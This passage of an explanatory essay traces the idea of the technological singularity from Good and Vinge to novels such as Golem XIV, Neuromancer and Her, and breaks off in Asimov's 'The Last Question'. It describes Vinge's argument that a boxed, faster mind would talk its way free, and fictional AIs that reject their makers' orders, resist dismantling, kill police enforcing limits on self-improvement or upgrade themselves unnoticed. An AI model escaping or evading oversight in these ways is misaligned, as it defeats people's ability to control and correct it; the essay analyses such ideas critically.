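# Singularity stories: artificial intelligence that passes beyond human understanding and merges with computation

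## What "singularity" means: von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history after which present ways of predicting human affairs no longer work. Most writers place it at the moment when machines become more intelligent than people and start to design their own successors. Novelists have imagined machines that pass beyond human understanding, physicists and futurists have described a universe that ends as a computer, and in 2026 some heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun. Much of the vocabulary comes from three short texts: a sentence in a 1958 obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, a few paragraphs by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, and a 1993 symposium paper by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer.

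The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero.

### Von Neumann's remark

Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who had known von Neumann for 25 years, wrote his obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it he recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and of changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

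Ulam reported nothing more of the conversation. He gave no date for it, named no cause for the break and did not mention intelligent machines. He also put the remark in his own words, without the quotation marks he used for the sentence just before it, on how the interests of humanity may change. A smaller reason for caution is that in a December 1957 letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam described his first draft as uncorrected and written in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected time for changes.

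A passage on the next page of the obituary suggests what the word may have meant to the two men. According to Ulam, von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is a technique for extending a function from a region where its values are known into one where they are not, and a singularity is a point that the technique cannot pass through. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, but a mathematician could easily read the singularity as the point where extrapolation from the past fails. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War proved correct, but he was wrong to expect another calamity almost directly after it.

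### Good's argument

The missing cause came from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of this long chapter concerns memory and meaning in the brain. The argument about machines occupies a few sentences near the beginning, and one can set it out in steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
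2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design still better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

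Step 3 needs an argument, because a machine that is better than every human engineer might still fail to improve on its own design. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that a machine more intelligent than humans will also be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine that humans can design. If humans designed the machine, it is one of the machines that humans can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same holds for its successor.

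Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but step 4 rests on two further assumptions. One is that machines will do what they are capable of doing. A disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention, which Chalmers called defeaters, could each keep a capable system from building its successor. The other assumption is that the gains from one machine to the next do not shrink too quickly. A series of machines can improve forever and still stay below a ceiling, just as the series 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on never reaches 2. Good's reasoning yields a rising sequence, but whether the gains are large enough for an explosion has to be worked out from growth equations and data, because it cannot follow from a definition.

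The argument also does not show that anyone will build the first ultraintelligent machine. For that, Good relied on a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied, without deriving the figure, that it was fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

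Good thought it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. In one story he discussed, a machine refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Retellings easily lose the condition in step 5; Chalmers ends his quotation of Good just before it. The condition turns what would read as a promise into an odd gamble, since humans would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it. Good (1959) had been blunter in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that the outcome could be "a Utopia" or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965, starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes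 had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, he valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". Yet the 1965 chapter opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good considered it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did.

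### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge had used the word "singularity" in a magazine article in 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, his paper for a NASA symposium ten years later, spread the term. Vinge (1993) saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, which would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Good had foreseen runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its worst consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

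He named four routes by which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between a computer and its user may become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhuman.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

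Only one of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called the others intelligence amplification and expected them to be easier to achieve, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. He had hoped they would also be safer, but in the end he was not sure, partly because humans carry an evolved tendency toward deadly competition into whatever they become.

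Vinge based his dates on progress in computer hardware, on which every route except the biological one depends. Hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, and from this trend he inferred that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. An acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He attached no probability to this range, which ends in about four years.

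Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came, which few writers of such stories do. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had estimated that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case existing hardware might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off early in the new century because engineers could not automate the design work. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever wake up, and progress would end.

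However, Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible at all, it was inevitable. He argued that every advance in automation confers an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) noted that this argument from human rivalry was absent from Vinge's 1983 article. They count competition as a third driver of the supposed transformation, alongside technological acceleration and the intelligence explosion. It is also the weakest part of the case for inevitability, because rivalry makes a ban hard to keep but not necessarily impossible.

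Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had felt the approach of the singularity before anyone else. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, and more and more of them met what he called "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led to the unknowable within a short time. Even an empire confined to the solar system seemed to require superhuman minds. Such a future is hard to write about as well as to predict, because an author cannot write out the reasoning of a character who thinks better than any author can.

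Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. He introduced it in a dispute with the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge replied with the example of a person locked in a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge argued that, given some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find a piece of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The example assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on the advice, and both assumptions are open to dispute. Vinge was more interested in strong superhumanity, because he considered a mind that was merely fast to be the less extreme case.

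A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human mind in how it is built, as a human mind differs from a dog's. Vinge illustrated this by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed. At a millionfold speed, a thousand years of dog life would pass in under nine hours, but Vinge suggested that they would not add up to one human insight. Rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might produce a different result.

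The last pages describe what such minds would be like. In both the original and the slightly changed version for *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge began with the most favorable case, in which humans become their own successors and live as long as they wish. He argued that a mind that never grows cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop more than a person. A mind that does grow will eventually look back on its original self and find little in common with it. He also expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows. Once they could copy and merge parts of an ego, and enlarge or shrink self-awareness to suit the problem, it would no longer be clear where one individual ended and another began. Vinge concluded that the new era would not fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging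 minds with limited communication between them.

This picture is in some tension with the metaphor of an opaque wall. If the future after the singularity were wholly unknowable, Vinge could not have known that egos would merge in it. He inferred the merging from a single property of future minds, that they can be copied and linked at high speed, without guessing what those minds would think, so the future is less hidden than the metaphor implies.

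### Three claims under one word

By the 2000s, "singularity" covered several ideas that people seldom kept apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, separated three of them in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog and gave each a modest core and a strong version.

Accelerating change is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong version, technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and a forecaster can predict the dates of future inventions fairly precisely. The claim is older than the computer. As Fisher and Severini recount, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output, extended his law of acceleration to thought, and in 1909 predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

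Good's intelligence explosion is the claim that because intelligence produces technology, technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and machines far surpass the human level before physical limits stop the process.

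Vinge's singularity is a limit to prediction, which Yudkowsky called the "event horizon" after the boundary of a black hole. The core claim is that a world with smarter-than-human minds will differ in kind from the present one and be stranger than most science fiction. The strong version adds that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent. On this view, predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing as well as Deep Blue, and the future after superhuman minds is therefore absolutely unpredictable. This goes too far, because a weak player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict with great confidence who will win.

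Yudkowsky thinks the three core claims support one another, but their strong versions tend to conflict. For example, predicting 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the claim that prediction fails after that point. It also contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion, in which progress departs from the old trend as soon as machines take over the research.

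Each claim can also be true alone. Suppose that engineers get better tools every decade and technology advances at an ever faster pace, yet no machine ever surpasses the engineers at design. That world has accelerating change, but forecasters may still predict its future well. Now suppose that technology advances slowly for a century until one laboratory builds a machine that designs a better one, and so on up to the limits of physics. If the machines are docile in Good's sense and their owners use them only to prove theorems, an intelligence explosion has happened without any earlier acceleration, and daily life may remain quite predictable. Finally, suppose that biologists, after long, slow work, produce a single superhuman person who cannot improve any further. There is no accelerating change or intelligence explosion, but nobody else can foresee what this person will do next.

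Finer divisions are possible. Chalmers separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers design still faster ones at intervals of two years, one year, six months and so on, a series that adds up to only four years. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Three are enough for most purposes, and many disputes over whether "the singularity" is near are between people who hold different theories.

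### Superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and takeoff

The term "superintelligence" has largely replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine". It means an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Chalmers proposed counting an intelligence as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison assumes that different kinds of minds can be placed on a common scale. Chalmers acknowledged this assumption, and some critics reject it.

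Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A system does not have to rewrite itself, since it can help build the next one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, distinguishes feedback loops that run through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only training a new model. The chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories.

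Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which may take hours or decades. Vinge mentioned a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take only hours. Chalmers thought "within years" a reasonable guess for each of the two steps from human-level AI to superintelligence, though he stipulated "within decades" to keep his argument cautious. Human researchers might bring about a takeoff without recursive self-improvement. A takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement could still be slow, because each round of research may be harder than the one before.

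### Four ways to be beyond understanding

Stories of the singularity usually have a moment at which people cease to understand the machine. This can mean four different things.

A machine may work too fast for people to follow, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity. The only obstacle to understanding it is time. A chess program can finish a game in less than a second, too fast for any spectator to follow, but anyone with a record of the moves can replay them over an afternoon. People can still find out what the machine did, but they may find out too late to intervene, which matters a great deal for safety.

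A machine may produce more than people can check, even if they could check any single page. If a system writes 10,000 pages of mathematics a day and a mathematician needs an hour to check each page, checking one day's output would take 1,250 mathematicians eight hours. Sampling, a larger staff or automatic checking can all help, but people must then trust the sample, the staff or the checker. An archive that grows slowly presents the same problem if it grows for long enough.

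A machine may have internals that nobody can read. Training a neural network sets a very large number of numerical values, which together produce its behaviour. An engineer can print out every value and still not know why the network gave a particular answer, even a plain yes or no. Good partly anticipated this. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought its builders might not need detailed knowledge of semantics because the network would largely handle it. But even quite modest networks have unreadable internals, so these are no sign of superior intelligence, and better inspection tools may reduce the problem.

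Or a machine may have thoughts that no human could grasp even with unlimited time. This is Vinge's strong superhumanity, and slow replay, extra staff and perfect access to the internals would not help, any more than they would help the dog. Only this one of the four is a permanent limit, and the evidence for it is the weakest, since Vinge offered an analogy and no demonstration. Humans may differ from dogs in a relevant way, because they have language and writing and, with enough paper, can follow any finite argument one step at a time. But following each step of a proof is not the same as seeing why the theorem is true. It is an open question whether a mind could exist whose every step a human could verify, but whose thought no human could ever understand.

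## Machines that leave humans behind: Golem XIV, Neuromancer and Her

Vinge pointed out that no author can write out the reasoning of a superhuman character, but authors have still tried. *Golem XIV*, *Neuromancer* and *Her* each follow an AI that outgrows the work its makers gave it and then goes where people cannot follow. These machines lose interest in humanity rather than conquering it or wiping it out. Each story ends in an ascension, an outcome in which the AI becomes a new sort of entity and leaves human concerns behind.

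### Golem XIV

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem presented *Golem XIV* as an edition of lectures that a military computer gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He published the first part in 1973 in *Imaginary Magnitude*, a collection of introductions to books that do not exist, and the complete work in 1981. The complete work consists of a foreword by a scientist named Irving Creve, a hostile second introduction from the Pentagon, instructions for visitors, two lectures and an afterword dated 2047.

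Creve's foreword tells how the machine came about. After the nuclear arms race stalls, the United States starts a race in strategic thought. Until about 2000, engineers design every computer themselves. Then they let new generations of machine minds breed inside the national computer network, mostly at night, when demand is low, and get through sixty-five generations in barely a decade. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, read Lem's expectation that people would evolve machine minds rather than design them as an anticipation of deep learning. The two are partly alike, since engineers who train a neural network do not write its thoughts either, but they do adjust it towards a goal they have chosen.

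The builders in the story also choose the machines' goals. Instead of a code of ethics, they implant obedience to the President and the national interest as something like an instinct, which a mind cannot remove at will. A professor named Eldon Patch warns that an advanced enough machine may come to question every implanted value and find a way round any it cannot resist directly. Officials ridicule him. Good's whole promise depended on a docile machine, but docility is the first thing to fail in this story. In 2023 Golem XII refuses to work with a general after estimating his intelligence. Its successor, Golem XIV, tells the military staff that it has no interest in the supremacy of Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it holds to this when they threaten to dismantle it. Another prototype declares that geopolitical problems are nothing compared with ontological ones.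 The government has spent $276 billion on what Creve calls "a set of luminal philosophers" ("luminal" because they run on light).

Recursive self-improvement, carried out in secret, set off the change. In the Pentagon's introduction, the writer insists that the engineers knew they could not directly assemble a mind greater than their own. They planned an embryo that would develop by its own efforts, provided that it started above a certain threshold of rationality, which he compares to the critical mass of uranium. Yudkowsky used the same comparison decades later. Golem crossed the threshold, became its own builder, and told nobody. When a committee of Congress asked about this, it answered that Daedalus had not informed Minos about the properties of feathers and wax either. Owczarek, in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej*, reads the book as an example of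 a technological singularity.

#### A ladder of minds

The last lecture sets out a theory of levels of intelligence, which Golem calls toposophy. Golem puts the human brain at zero on a scale, with animal brains below it. If someone enlarged a human brain step by step, its IQ would climb to 200, 300 or 400, and then the brain would stop working, because it would be too large to work as a human mind but too small to work as the next kind. Golem calls this gap between levels a "zone of silence". Above it lies a different kind of intelligence, then another zone, and so on for an unknown number of levels. Natural evolution cannot cross even the first zone, because it moves in small steps and every creature on the way has to survive.

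Golem crossed the zone by dividing itself in two, so that one part could rebuild the other. It also kept a rescue program to revive it if it failed, but learned afterwards that the program could not have worked and that it had been lucky. According to the lecture, a mind below a zone cannot tell whether it will get through or be trapped, because it can describe itself only with the means of its own level, and planning a safe next step would require the richer means of the level above. Golem XIV says that Golem XIII, which the engineers had scrapped as schizophrenic, had climbed higher by a harder route and got stuck.

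Good expected each machine to design a better one, but a mind on Lem's ladder cannot knowingly design its successor, so each step is a gamble that may end the series. A mind that has crossed two or three zones cannot infer that it will cross the next, since it may have taken a form that cannot ascend further. Golem compares such forms to insects, which keep producing new species but can never undo the early "decision" to wear their skeletons on the outside.

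One machine, Honest Annie, ranks above Golem. Her name is short for "annihilator", and she was the military's last hope. She received the usual education for nine months and then stopped answering. Golem calls her its cousin and has about as much trouble talking to her as people have talking to Golem. It reveals that she needs no electricity because she can release nuclear energy by thinking. Chemical changes allow an ordinary brain to think, but Annie's thoughts are arranged so precisely that they change the matter carrying them.

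Golem derives the higher levels of intelligence from their energy requirements. A mind of the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and one of the eighteenth would turn the continents to lava, so a growing mind has to leave Earth. It might settle in a ring around a star and later think using the star's light and gas. At these upper levels, the computer and the computation are no longer separate. Astronomers may have photographed such minds for years without recognizing them. Golem promises to show how an intelligence can become independent of its body, replace the body with the world, and finally leave both, though it admits it does not know where the last step leads.

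#### Writing a mind without a personality

People fail to understand Golem for several reasons. It can form thoughts up to 400,000 times faster than a human, so an hour of its thinking would take more than 45 years to say at human speed. Creve also says that most of what Golem told its visitors is unsuitable for publication, either because no living person could understand it or because it presupposes extensive specialist knowledge. Only the first of these two reasons amounts to strong superhumanity, which humans could not match even with more time, and Creve does not say how the editors told the two apart. In the early months Golem's talk would suddenly become too difficult to follow, which the staff called its "escape". Later it held back, like a trained elephant taking care not to injure people.

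Lem avoided most of the difficulty of writing such a mind by keeping it out of view. Annie, the more advanced machine, says nothing. Readers meet Golem through human witnesses, who disagree about it, and through lectures that it simplifies for a human audience. It repeatedly warns that its images are false. It describes its own thinking as a hybrid of thinking a thing and creating it, and says the audience will have to take its word for this.

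Lem also gave Golem no character or emotions of its own, though novelists usually rely on these to make a mind intelligible. He explained that while writing the lectures he had concluded that a brain can be separated from a personality. Golem puts on a personality as a mask for the benefit of its hosts, and shares only curiosity with people. Lem said that many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of man were his own, stated with more emphasis and pathos, though he did not share its opinion that human emotions are redundant. Because a human wrote everything Golem says, readers can check only a very clever human's essay, and they depend on other characters' testimony for the rest of the superhuman mind.

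#### The silence

A few hours after the lecture, at 2:10 in the morning, power consumption rises in the buildings that house Golem and Annie. Golem draws 90 percent of its permitted supply for nine minutes. Then consumption stops completely, and neither machine ever responds again. Specialists who open Golem a month later find a worn contact and weak radioactivity. Most of them conclude that the machines damaged themselves on purpose, so that nobody could revive them. The afterword, by a former member of the MIT group, goes through the explanations in circulation:

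- Golem and Annie may have left for a higher level. The narrator reads the last lecture as a farewell, since Golem remarked in it that its cousin was preparing for further travel, and further growth on Earth was physically impossible.
- They may have tried to climb and failed, as Golem XIII had. The narrator allows this too.
- Golem may have been ill. Television commentators decide that great intellectual power burns out quickly and that toposophy was paranoid raving.
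- Newspapers report a suicide. The narrator never believed this, and he points out that Golem looked after its own temperature and atmosphere and could have put an end to itself at any time.
- Human hostility may have driven it away. A terrorist group, the "Hussites", had tried to blow up both machines and had met with jammed brakes, illness, a fire and finally an explosion that killed four of its members. It then built an atomic bomb. The narrator suspects that Annie caused the accidents, in the spirit of someone swatting flies, but he treats the plot as only one of many incidents that showed Golem how people reacted to its presence.

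Even the Hussites believe for months that the silence is a trick. Nobody can tell from the physical evidence whether an ascent succeeded or was fatal, because both leave a surge of power followed by dead hardware. Toposophy predicts this uncertainty, since it holds that a lower mind can never see what happens above it. But a worthless theory could make the same prediction, and the humans in the story could observe nothing that would show it was worthless.

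### Neuromancer

In the near future of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the law forbids recursive self-improvement by AIs. An AI may hold limited citizenship, but a police force named after the mathematician Alan Turing monitors all of them. The recorded mind of a dead hacker tells Case, a living hacker, that every AI has the equivalent of a shotgun wired to its forehead, and that the Turing police will erase any AI that starts to work out how to make itself smarter.

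The Tessier-Ashpool family lives in an orbiting villa and owns two AIs. Wintermute plans and acts in the world, but it has no personality of its own. Neuromancer has one, and can preserve the personalities of the dead. Wintermute compares itself to part of a man whose brain lobes have been severed, and it wants to join the other half. It cannot do this alone, so it recruits Case to break through the electronic defences with a military virus and sends the mercenary Molly into the villa, where a member of the family must speak a password that Wintermute's design prevents it from knowing. When three Turing agents arrest Case, one of them tells him that he does not care about his species and compares his bargain to a pact with a demon. Wintermute kills all three. Neuromancer does not want the union, and tries to hold Case in a simulated world with a copy of his dead girlfriend.

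Wintermute does not know why it wants this. It tells Case it is under a compulsion, like a salmon that has to swim upstream. Case later infers that Marie-France Tessier, who commissioned both machines, built the compulsion in. She had imagined her family living in symbiosis with AIs that would make the company's decisions for it. Unlike Golem, which rejects its makers' purpose, Wintermute carries out the purpose of a woman who has been dead for years by rebelling against the law. A human design and human accomplices trigger the ascension, and no mind in the novel ascends through its own research.

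After the union, the new entity appears on a wall screen with a face that Wintermute used to borrow and tells Case, "I'm the matrix." The matrix is the worldwide data network, which users experience as a three-dimensional space. The entity describes itself as the sum of the whole system. Case asks whether it now runs the world, or is God. It answers that things are no different, and that it talks to its own kind. It has found another such mind, in the Centauri system, through radio transmissions recorded in the 1970s. Before the union, nobody on Earth could recognize the signals.

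Gibson claims less for his machine than Lem does for Golem. Wintermute says that relaying its speculations about its own motives would take a couple of Case's lifetimes, an obstacle that a longer life would remove. The merged entity speaks in short, plain sentences that Case follows easily, but he learns almost nothing about what it does. Gibson leaves open whether Case could understand more if it told him more.

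Gibson also uses a mask. Wintermute lacks a personality, so it has to appear to Case as people from his past, whose slang and mannerisms give the reader something human to recognize. Gibson gives the merged mind about a page of conversation and then ends the book. In the sequel, *Count Zero* (1986), beings in the matrix present themselves as the gods of Haitian Vodou, so the reader still sees them only in a form that people already knew.

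### Her

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore Twombly, a lonely man who writes personal letters for other people, buys an operating system that speaks to him with a woman's voice. When he asks her name, she reads a book of 180,000 baby names in two hundredths of a second and chooses Samantha. She tells him that she grows through her experiences, as he does. She sorts his mail, gets his letters published and falls in love with him, and for a time she is unhappy that she has no body.

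No single event sets off Samantha's ascension. She begins to spend time with other operating systems, and a group of them uses the writings of the philosopher Alan Watts, who died in 1973, to build a new version of him. She tells Theodore that she is having feelings that perhaps nobody has had before and that there are no words for. She then asks whether he would mind if she kept talking to Watts "post-verbally", a conversation the audience does not hear.

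One day Theodore cannot reach Samantha. When she returns, she explains that she and other operating systems have written an upgrade that lets them "move past matter as our processing platform". The group is recursively improving itself, and the film never shows the company that sold the product noticing. Theodore sees people in the street talking to their devices and asks whether she is talking to anyone else at that moment. She is talking to 8,316 others, and she is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards all the operating systems leave together. Samantha compares her life with Theodore to a book that she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words have become almost infinite. She says it would be hard to explain where she is going, but he should come and find her if he ever gets there.

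Samantha differs from Theodore mostly in speed and in how many conversations she can hold at once. A mind as fast as Golem's could hold 8,316 conversations using about 2 percent of its time. Golem, which attends several meetings at once, says only that its attention is more divisible than a human's, and doesn't claim a higher kind of intelligence because of it. Samantha's image of the slow book also describes a very fast mind waiting for a slow one. Her claims about wordless feelings and a place outside the physical world go further, because they imply thoughts that Theodore could not have at any speed, but she gives no example of one.

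The move beyond matter in *Her* is the least worked-out idea in the three stories. Every known computation needs a physical carrier, whether electric charge, light or ink on paper. Lem lets his minds abandon machines too, but he gives them stars to think with and estimates how much energy each level would need. Jonze gives no mechanism. He stays with Theodore throughout, so the viewer sees only what Theodore would notice, mainly pauses, absences and a rather kind farewell. This works well as a way of writing a superior mind, because people know from experience what it is like when somebody they love outgrows them. But it also replaces the problem of understanding Samantha with the more familiar problem of being outgrown.

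### Are any thoughts closed to humans in principle?

*Golem XIV* and the later scenes of *Her* depend on the premise that some thoughts would remain closed to people however long they had. Vinge supported this premise only with his analogy of the dog. The British philosopher Colin McGinn gave an exact definition and an argument in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if the procedures by which it forms concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. A monkey, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron, however much time it has. Electrons exist all the same, so a property can be real even if a mind is closed to it. Humans also evolved their concept-forming procedures, and McGinn saw no reason why these should cover everything.

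McGinn's test case was consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, and asked how people could find that property. Introspection shows them their experiences, but not how these depend on the brain. When they observe the brain, they see matter arranged in space, which never looks like an experience. McGinn argued that inference doesn't help either, because explaining facts about matter only ever requires more concepts about matter. People would then be unable to discover the property, although it might be quite simple, and a differently built mind might find it obvious.

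The claim about inference is doubtful, since physicists have reached concepts, such as curved spacetime, that do not much resemble anything they observed. Daniel Dennett attacked the comparison with animals in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey is never baffled by a question about electrons because it cannot understand the question, whereas people can ask how the brain produces experience. McGinn could fairly reply that being able to ask a question does not guarantee an answer. But a believer in closure then has trouble giving a clear example, because any example he can state is already partly open to him. Centuries of failure do not settle the matter either, since a very hard problem could also go unsolved for that long.

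On Lem's ladder, closure comes in levels because minds can work only in certain configurations, with gaps between them, and a mind in one configuration lacks the means to describe the next. These gaps are obstacles to becoming a higher mind, but they don't show that a lower mind could not understand what a higher one thinks. Many people who could never compose a fugue can follow one. Golem also appeals to Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic, with axioms that a machine could list, contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. This is weak support, because mathematicians understand such statements and can sometimes prove them in a stronger system.

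The afterword also contains an example that suggests the opposite. Its narrator remarks that alchemists given quantum mechanics would not have known what to do with it. That is surely right, but physicists with the same kind of brain later worked it out. The alchemists lacked several centuries of mathematics and experiment, and nothing suggests that they needed a higher kind of mind.

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computing, defends the opposite position in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that a universal computer with enough time and memory can run any program that any other computer can run, and that, by the laws of physics as he understands them, it can simulate any physical object, including any brain. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out the same steps. Other minds may therefore be faster or have more memory, but people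 can make up both differences with their own machines.

Carrying out steps doesn't require understanding them, so Deutsch also claims that people are "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that any mind could create, by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. He compares this to other systems that become universal all at once. Tally marks become unwieldy as numbers grow, but a system of digits with a few rules can represent every whole number, and no other system can represent more. On this view Vinge's analogy fails, because dogs are below the threshold of universality and humans are above it, so no mind could surpass humans in the way that humans surpass dogs. Lem and Deutsch agree that minds can differ in kind, but disagree about whether there is one threshold or a series.

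Deutsch adds that if part of the world were beyond explanation and yet affected the rest, people could say nothing better about it than that Zeus rules there, and their explanations of the familiar part would be suspect too. This is a good reason never to give up on a problem as beyond explanation, but a weaker reason to think that everything can be explained, since part of the world could be inexplicable however inconvenient that would be for the people who investigate it.

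The second claim also lacks the support that the first one has. Mathematicians can prove what a universal computer can do because they have an exact definition of computing, but nobody has a comparable definition of explaining. Deutsch himself says that nobody yet knows how human creativity works. The philosopher John Searle showed why this gap matters in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. A clerk who worked through Golem's program on paper would likewise produce all of Golem's answers, and might understand none of them.

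Deutsch's argument also depends heavily on thephrase "given time and memory". A year of Golem's thinking would take 400,000 years to recite, which is longer than our species has existed. One of Golem's ideas might also make sense only to a mind that held a million parts of it in view at once. People might divide the idea into pieces and summarize each piece, as they do with a long proof, but Deutsch offers no guarantee that every idea can be divided this way. If this one could not, they would have to add memory to their brains. Deutsch would accept this, since he counts any universal explainer as a person, whatever it is made of. Golem recommends something similar when it tells its audience that people can be saved only by changing people. It expects that those who follow this advice will no longer be human. McGinn could agree with both Deutsch and Golem, because his claim was only about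 the mind that humans have now.

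## Humanity taken into the machine: "The Last Question" and The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

Golem and Samantha go where people cannot follow, but in stories of absorption, people's minds, or the matter those minds depend on, become part of a computation. In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), this is the happy end of human history. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel that the programmer Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002, it is an accident that the heroine wants to undo.

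### "The Last Question"

Asimov's short story "The Last Question" covers ten trillion years in seven scenes. In each of the first six, somebody asks a computer whether entropy can be reversed. In the seventh, the computer finds the answer.

Entropy measures, roughly, how evenly energy has spread out. A hot star in cold space has low entropy, and heat flowing from the star can drive a plant, an engine or a computer. Once everything has reached the same temperature, the energy still exists but can no longer do work. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of the food inside it but raises the entropy of the kitchen by more. Physicists call the final state of the universe heat death. The popular science programme StarTalk (2016) described it as a state in which even the black holes have evaporated,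 leaving electrons and photons too far apart to interact.

"The Last Question" opens in 2061, a week after a computer called Multivac has worked out how to run the whole Earth on solar power. Two of its attendants, Adell and Lupov, are drinking in the underground chambers. Adell says people now have enough energy forever, but Lupov objects that the sun will last only ten billion years and the other stars will go out too. They bet five dollars on it and ask Multivac how the net entropy of the universe could be massively decreased. It prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER."

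In the second scene a family is travelling to a new planet. The two small daughters cry when they hear that the stars will run down, so their father asks the ship's computer. He gets the same reply, but he hides it and makes up the answer that the machine will take care of everything when the time comes, which turns out to be true.

Some 20,000 years after the invention of solar power, two immortal officials worry about overcrowding. The population doubles every ten years, and one of them calculates that people will fill a thousand galaxies in a century and a million in a thousand years. The first figure is correct, but in the second he greatly underestimates the exponential growth he is warning about. At that rate people would fill a million galaxies in 200 years, and the hundred billion his colleague mentions in less than 400. The officials put the question to the Galactic AC, again without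 success.

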